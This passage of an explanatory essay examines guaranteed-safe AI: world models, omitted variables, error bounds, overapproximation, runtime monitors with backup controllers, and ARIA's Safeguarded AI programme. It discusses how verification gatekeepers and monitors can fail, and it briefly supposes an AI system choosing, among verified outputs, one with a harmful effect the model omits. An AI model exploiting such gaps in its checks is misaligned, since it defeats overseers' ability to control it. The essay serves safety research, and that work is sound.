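In the formal definition, a world model is a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the system's observations. The specification assigns each combination of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. None of these objects is defined in terms of the real world, so a system with a badly wrong world model can satisfy the formal definition. Only the informal definition requires the world model to cover all relevant effects.

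Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if somebody succeeded in building it. Their scale doesn't mention omitted variables directly, but each level implies a different reason for leaving one out:

| Level | World model | Reason for omitting a variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions implicit in the training data | Nobody has stated one |
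| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator predicts well without it |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | Established models do without it |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts judge it irrelevant |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws | The proof covers its effects |
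| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | The guarantee does not depend on it |

Good predictions, the reason given at Level 1, are weak grounds for omitting a variable. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting rewards but differ in a variable that the system needs to act safely. In its hypothetical example, a robot's internal state loses track of an obstacle that is out of sight, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it.

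Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even at Level 4, a modeller has to infer some facts from data, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. They also suggest that a modeller might use different levels within one system, treating sensors at Level 5 but social phenomena less rigorously.

### What the error formula takes for granted

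Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose a policy provably satisfies the specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the guaranteed probability is about 37%. To guarantee 99% over the same 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001. The real probability may be much higher than the guarantee, since many model errors cause no harm.

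The formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given that there has been none so far. An average error rate isn't enough. Suppose the model of a car omits wear in the brakes, and the brakes will fail at one of the next 1,000 steps, each equally likely. At the start, the chance of an error at any particular step is 0.001, but the chance of getting through all 1,000 steps without an error is zero. An omitted variable can also make the formula too pessimistic. If one patient in 1,000 has a gene that makes the model wrong at every step, the average error rate is also 0.001, but 99.9% of patients will get through without an error.

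The limit must also hold for the outputs the AI system will actually choose, and for the whole period. If other drivers adapt to the car and ε rises from 0.001 to 0.01 halfway through the 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls from 37% to 0.4%.

A tester who sees about 3,000 steps without an error can be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.001 under the conditions of the test. That bound is not guaranteed to hold if an omitted variable changes afterwards. The model can include uncertainty about its own variables, but it contains no information about how often the omitted ones will matter.

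Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss Bayesian inference, which gives probabilities to many possible world models and updates them as data arrive. This works only for models that a person or program has included, and the data may not distinguish between them. Suppose an analyst gives equal probability to the hospital with compensating doctors and the one with no hidden cause. Setting a dose of 3 has a 19% chance of producing a toxic level in the first and a 0.2% chance in the second, so the average is about 9.4%. Both hospitals produce the same records, so more records will not change this average. An analyst who treats the two as a set without probabilities has to plan for 19%, and one who has never thought of compensating doctors will report 0.2%.

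### An audit of the criteria

Proof, data and design can each support a claim that an omission is harmless. For every criterion, something is left to assume:

| Criterion | What proof inside the model can establish | What data can refute | What design can secure | What stays assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-separation | Which independences follow from the graph | Independences between measured variables | A missing arrow, by physically separating two parts | The other missing arrows |
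| Causal sufficiency | The effects of interventions, if it holds | Sufficiency, given a further assumption such as faithfulness | No common cause of output and outcome, by choosing outputs at random | No omitted common cause of any other pair |
| Markov blanket | Which variables form a blanket in a given graph | The blanket, if a measured variable outside it improves predictions | Fewer channels between inside and outside | Unmeasured variables add nothing, and conditions stay the same |
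| Weak exogeneity | Whether the conditional model determines the parameter | Exogeneity for a causal effect, given a valid instrument | A regression slope equal to the causal effect, by choosing inputs at random | The parameter is the one that matters for safety |
| Strong exogeneity | Whether the system's program reads past outcomes | The absence of feedback, if past outcomes predict inputs | No feedback, by fixing all outputs in advance | No feedback through unrecorded variables |
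| Super exogeneity | Which changes preserve the relationship in a given causal model | Invariance to changes that have already happened | Outputs that stay within the range already tried | Invariance to new kinds of change |
| Bisimulation | Which states of a fuller model are equivalent | Equivalence, if merged states lead to different outcomes | Components that respond only to specified inputs | The fuller model is correct |

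A verifier only checks proofs within the model, so it can confirm that an independence follows from a graph but can't detect that the graph is missing an arrow. Data can sometimes reveal the missing arrow, but the tests often have little statistical power, and passing one is weaker evidence for the graph than failing one is against it.

Designing a system, unlike describing it, can change whether it meets these criteria. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether something in the clinical notes affects both the dose and the blood level. If doctors choose the dose, the auditor has to find out what they read and remembered. But engineers can cut off a dosing program's access to the notes, and the auditor can check that they have done so.

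### The regress argument

There is a general reason to doubt that proof alone could remove the assumptions. Let Z be any variable that the world model omits.

1. The safety proof is reliable only if Z makes no difference beyond what the model already allows for.
2. Showing this takes a claim about Z, for example that Z tells us nothing about the blood level once we know the dose and the clearance rate.
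3. To prove that claim, the modeller needs a larger model that contains Z.
4. The larger model omits some other variable, which could make the claim about Z false.

Each proof that an omission is harmless therefore depends on another omission being harmless, and no finite series of proofs removes this dependence.

For example, d-separation on the ward's graph showed that a model predicting the blood level from dose and clearance could omit kidney function. But suppose patients with kidney disease often take a second medicine that directly raises the level of the first drug. Kidney function then helps predict the level even when dose and clearance are known, through a path missing from the graph. The modeller can add the second medicine to the graph, but must then check what else it omits.

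The argument doesn't imply that any particular omission is dangerous, or that it is unreasonable to stop adding variables at some point. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to a similar objection that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right that the problem isn't unique to their approach, but a world model makes some assumptions more visible than others. An auditor can see that two variables have no arrow between them and ask why, but if nobody thought to include hearing, nothing in the model would prompt a question about it.

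The series of proofs might also end. Dalrymple and colleagues think that current physics is completely accurate in certain domains, so a model derived from it might need no further laws. It would still need facts about the starting state, and the same argument applies to any claim that those facts are complete.

A developer can look for support for the model without proving that Z is irrelevant. The developer can run an experiment that measures the effect of an output without anyone knowing about Z, make the model allow for every value of Z, or monitor for signs that the model is wrong.

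### Choosing outputs at random

If an AI system chooses doses at random, the outcomes at each dose show that dose's total effect, including effects through variables nobody has named. This avoids the third premise, because the evidence about Z does not come from a larger model. Such randomization gives the best evidence available for many systems, but the evidence covers only the outputs tried, the outcomes measured and the period observed.

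Trying every output is rarely possible. If about 300 patients receive a dose and none are harmed, we can be 95% confident that it harms fewer than 1% of patients. A treatment plan with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 versions, and it would take about a million patients to be 95% confident that all of them meet that limit. Testing a few plans and predicting the rest requires far fewer patients, but it also requires a model of how the choices combine, and that model can omit variables too.

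The trial also has to measure the right outcomes. A dose trial that records only nausea will not reveal hearing loss, however many patients take part. If the hearing loss takes a year to develop, a six-month trial will miss it even with hearing tests.

A further problem arises when people react to the AI systems as a group. In the earlier driving example, near misses per 1,000 hours were 20 − 4A + 2M, where A is the extra gap in seconds and M the number of cut-ins per hour. Suppose drivers can't tell which cars leave a gap, so they respond to the average gap Ā across all automated cars, with M = 2 + 3Ā. A company gives a random half of the cars a two-second gap and the rest none. The average gap is one second, so every car faces 5 cut-ins per hour:

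| | No extra gap | Two-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses in the trial, with half the cars in each group | 30 | 22 |
| Near misses if every car does the same | 24 | 28 |

The trial correctly finds that a car with the gap is safer than a car without it on the same roads. But it gives the wrong answer about adopting the gap everywhere, because the extra cut-ins also made the cars without it less safe. The company could randomise whole cities instead of cars, and wait long enough for drivers to adapt. It would then have far fewer independent comparisons, and people in some cities would spend that time on more dangerous roads.

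### Letting the omitted variable take any value

The second method requires everything the world model implies to be true, but doesn't require showing that Z is irrelevant. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, explains this method in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. For example, a model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact. In formal methods, a model is called sound if everything it implies is true. The world model has to be sound, but it doesn't have to be complete, which would mean that every truth follows from it.

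For a variable Z with possible values in some range, the calculation rests on the fact that an average can't exceed its largest term:

P(harm | do(a)) = Σ_z P(harm | do(a), z) P(z | do(a)) ≤ max over z of P(harm | do(a), z)

The bound does not depend on the distribution of Z, so it holds even if that distribution differs between hospitals or changes in response to the AI system. However, the range must include every value that Z takes, and the model must give the correct risk at each value.

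The dose example shows the drawback of this protection. Suppose the specification allows at most a 1% chance that the blood level exceeds 8, and the level is 2a − 2u plus noise of variance 1, where a is the dose and u is the clearance rate.

| What the model assumes about clearance | Largest dose that passes | Actual risk at that dose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the old regression without clearance) | 4.0 | 49% |
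| Normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 | 1.4 | 1% |
| Any value from −2 to 2 | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| Any value from −3 to 3 | −0.2 | 0.01% |

Doses are relative to the average, so the last model rejects even an average dose. The range from −2 to 2 is more useful, but about 2.3% of patients clear the drug more slowly than it covers. A patient with a clearance rate of −3 on the dose that passed would have more than a one-in-three chance of a toxic level. Measuring clearance would help more than any choice of range, because a patient known to have exactly average clearance could take a dose of 2.8.

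Modellers can treat people's behaviour in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check them all. In the driving example, if drivers react with strength k, a two-second gap leads to 16 + 4k near misses, so a limit of 30 holds for every k up to 3.5. At k = 4 there are 32 near misses and the guarantee fails.

A modeller can allow even for variables that nobody has thought of, for example by assuming that everything outside the model together raises the blood level by at most 2. This assumption replaces separate claims about each omitted variable, which ends the regress, but it also needs evidence. Experience on the ward might support it, but would no longer do so if the kitchen started serving much more grapefruit juice.

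In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) doubted that overapproximation would work for a car in rush-hour traffic, where they thought it might be impossible even to define all the variables that matter. They added that if the model allows too many behaviours, the verifier becomes useless because it reports too many failures that could never happen. Seshia later co-authored the guaranteed-safe framework, which recommends overapproximation only where it is feasible.

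Ammann's best example of a workable bound is a test of whether a synthetic virus can enter human cells. Ammann proposes checking each protein that the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no combination lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. This check would avoid simulating the whole human body, which critics had argued was necessary to predict whether a synthetic virus is dangerous. It would also reject some helpful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

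If every route from the virus to infection passes through entry into a cell, a model that rules out entry can leave out the rest of the body. It still has to include all the relevant surface proteins and predict their interactions correctly. It also covers only infection, so a DNA sequence that encodes a toxin could pass the check.

### Monitoring the system while it runs

A developer can also accept that the model may be wrong and try to detect the error in time. Seshia and colleagues propose identifying assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee safety and that the system can check as it runs. A car that must keep a minimum distance from other objects might track the speeds of nearby vehicles and estimate their drivers' intentions. Ideally the assumptions would be as weak as possible, but the system may need stronger ones that are easier to monitor. As of 2017, the researchers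 had extracted suitable assumptions only in simple cases.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a system needs a trustworthy backup for when a monitor raises an alarm, since switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. Ammann describes a design with an advanced controller and a more conservative one. The verifier only has to show that, over the next couple of steps, the advanced controller will stay in states from which the conservative one can recover, not that it is safe indefinitely. This shortens the period over which the model has to be right, which limits the growth of errors in (1 − ε)ⁿ.

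How long it takes to detect a change depends heavily on what is monitored. When drivers' reactions to a two-second gap strengthened from k = 0.5 to k = 3, near misses rose from 18 to 28 per 1,000 hours and cut-ins from 3 to 8 per hour. A monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate needs over 4,000 hours of driving to have a 90% chance of detecting this change from near misses, but only about four hours from cut-ins. A large fleet would collect 4,000 hours quickly, but more than 100 near misses would occur during those hours.

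Some harms give no early signal. If a drug damages hearing after 90 days and a ward treats ten new patients a day, about 900 people will have taken it before the first case appears. Stopping the drug then would not help them. A monitor that never receives hearing test results would not raise an alarm.

The backup can also fail for the same reason as the main controller. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but over 112 metres on a wet road that halves its deceleration. If the world model omits whether the road is wet, the verifier will classify a 60-metre gap as recoverable even in the wet. The monitor may detect the error only when the car starts to brake.

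Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that has learned about a warehouse mainly from one corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, because it has never seen the forklifts that drive there. No prediction has failed, so comparing predictions with observations would give no warning. Delgrange suggests that the verifier mark the route as uncertified because the robot has too little experience of it, and update such judgements as data arrive. Existing estimates of a model's error often assume that the data distribution stays the same or that the system has explored everything. The proposal would help with unfamiliar places, but not if forklifts began to use the familiar corridor at night.

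### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, which is partly unknown. For instance, much of the RNA in the human body has no known function. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time listing threats directly and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem, but supports some formal verification work as part of a wider portfolio.

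Andrew Dickson made related objections in an essay that Ammann's reply quotes at length. Dickson argued that proofs will apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and that a useful model would need detailed data about its initial state. One of Dickson's examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had verified that its software was free of certain faults, but had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

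Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a sound model can allow for uncertainty about the initial state, that monitoring adds protection, and that other approaches to AI safety also rest on assumptions about the world. The requirement for complete data is too strong, because a bound that holds for every clearance rate from −2 to 2 doesn't require knowing a patient's exact rate. But a narrower form of Hatfield-Dodds's objection still holds, since someone has to justify that range.

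Moving the problem is still worthwhile if the new question is easier to answer. For example, it is easier to determine whether a virus can enter human cells than to predict everything it might do in a body. For a chatbot, it is hard to find a similar question that covers all the ways its advice could cause harm. Ammann doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, and expects it to work best where the science is solid and the dynamics aren't chaotic, as in electrical grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular people do.

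Ammann also proposes limiting how much the AI system can choose. If the verifier proves that a solution is both correct and unique, the AI system can only give it or decline to answer. It then can't search through many acceptable outputs and pick one with a harmful effect that the model omits. Dosing and driving seldom have a single acceptable solution, but a developer could still limit the number of options. Choosing among about 1,000 driving policies takes only ten bits of information, and that was enough to make selection dangerous in the earlier example.

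### How ARIA's programme has changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

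In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million investment in specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme would instead broaden its tools for modelling and verification.

Ammann, who has since become programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million went to the tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The question of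 omitted variables therefore becomes more important, because making proofs easier to find does not help determine which variables can be left out.

The programme still aims to model the wider world. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its theory teams are working towards languages that can "soundly over approximate" many kinds of application. For climate, epidemics and the economy, however, Ammann's thesis says that verifiers may have to check for consistency instead of correctness because the causal structure is uncertain. A model can be consistent with itself and with all the available evidence and still omit a common cause, as with the hospital records.

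ARIA says it is starting with cybersecurity because of urgency, quick feedback and earlier successes, so the change of direction is not evidence that open-world models have failed. But it is also unusually easy in cybersecurity to say what a model can leave out.

### Engineered systems and open ones

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), a call for proposals, defines "pure cyber" attacks as those carried out by sending bits through wires. It argues that there are limited ways to attack a system in this way, and that engineers could in principle describe them all. If they prove that the software stays within its specification for every possible input, they don't need to know who the attacker is or what the attacker wants. Overapproximation works well here because the bound is still useful when the bits can take any value.

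Seshia and colleagues made a similar point about the traditional successes of formal verification, such as device drivers. In those cases the interface between the system and its environment was well defined, so the environment could do anything the interface allowed, whereas nobody designed the interface between a car and the people around it.

The regress is also shorter in a computer. A proof about source code omits the compiler, which can introduce faults that weren't in the source. A proof about the compiled program omits the processor, and a proof about the processor's logic omits the physics of the chip. ARIA wants to extend proofs down through these layers because an attacker can still use any layer below the last verified one. The layers are few and people built them all, but official descriptions of processor behavior often run to hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, with ambiguities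 that come to light when two manufacturers interpret them differently.

Physical effects can also cross the boundary. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. In some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly accessing one row of cells can change the bits in a neighbouring row. Electrical interference between the rows was an omitted variable that attackers had an incentive to look for.

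ARIA's definition also excludes attacks that deceive people, exploit a badly configured system or tamper with a supplier's products. ARIA cites estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost comes from attacks outside the definition. ARIA acknowledges in its call that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real attack paths. An independent team therefore spends one week of every eight-week cycle trying to break what the others have built. This directly tests for omitted variables, though a week without a successful attack doesn't prove that nothing was omitted.

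A narrower specification can make it easier to justify leaving variables out of a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof would concern only the synthesiser and a list of prohibited sequences, so it would not need a model of the human body. However, the specification may then be incomplete, because the list may lack a dangerous sequence that nobody has identified.

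Electrical grids lie between the two kinds of system. Engineers know the equipment well, and Ammann suggests that the law of large numbers can sometimes take the place of a model of individual people. Suppose each of a million households has a 1% chance of running a 2-kilowatt appliance at a given moment. If they act independently, demand averages 20 megawatts with a standard deviation of only 0.2 megawatts, so a model can ignore why any one household turns its appliance on. If some event leads 10% of them to turn their appliances on together, demand rises to 200 megawatts. The model that treated the households as independent omitted this event, which is a common cause of their decisions. An AI system that manages the grid by sending every household the same price signal could be such a common cause.
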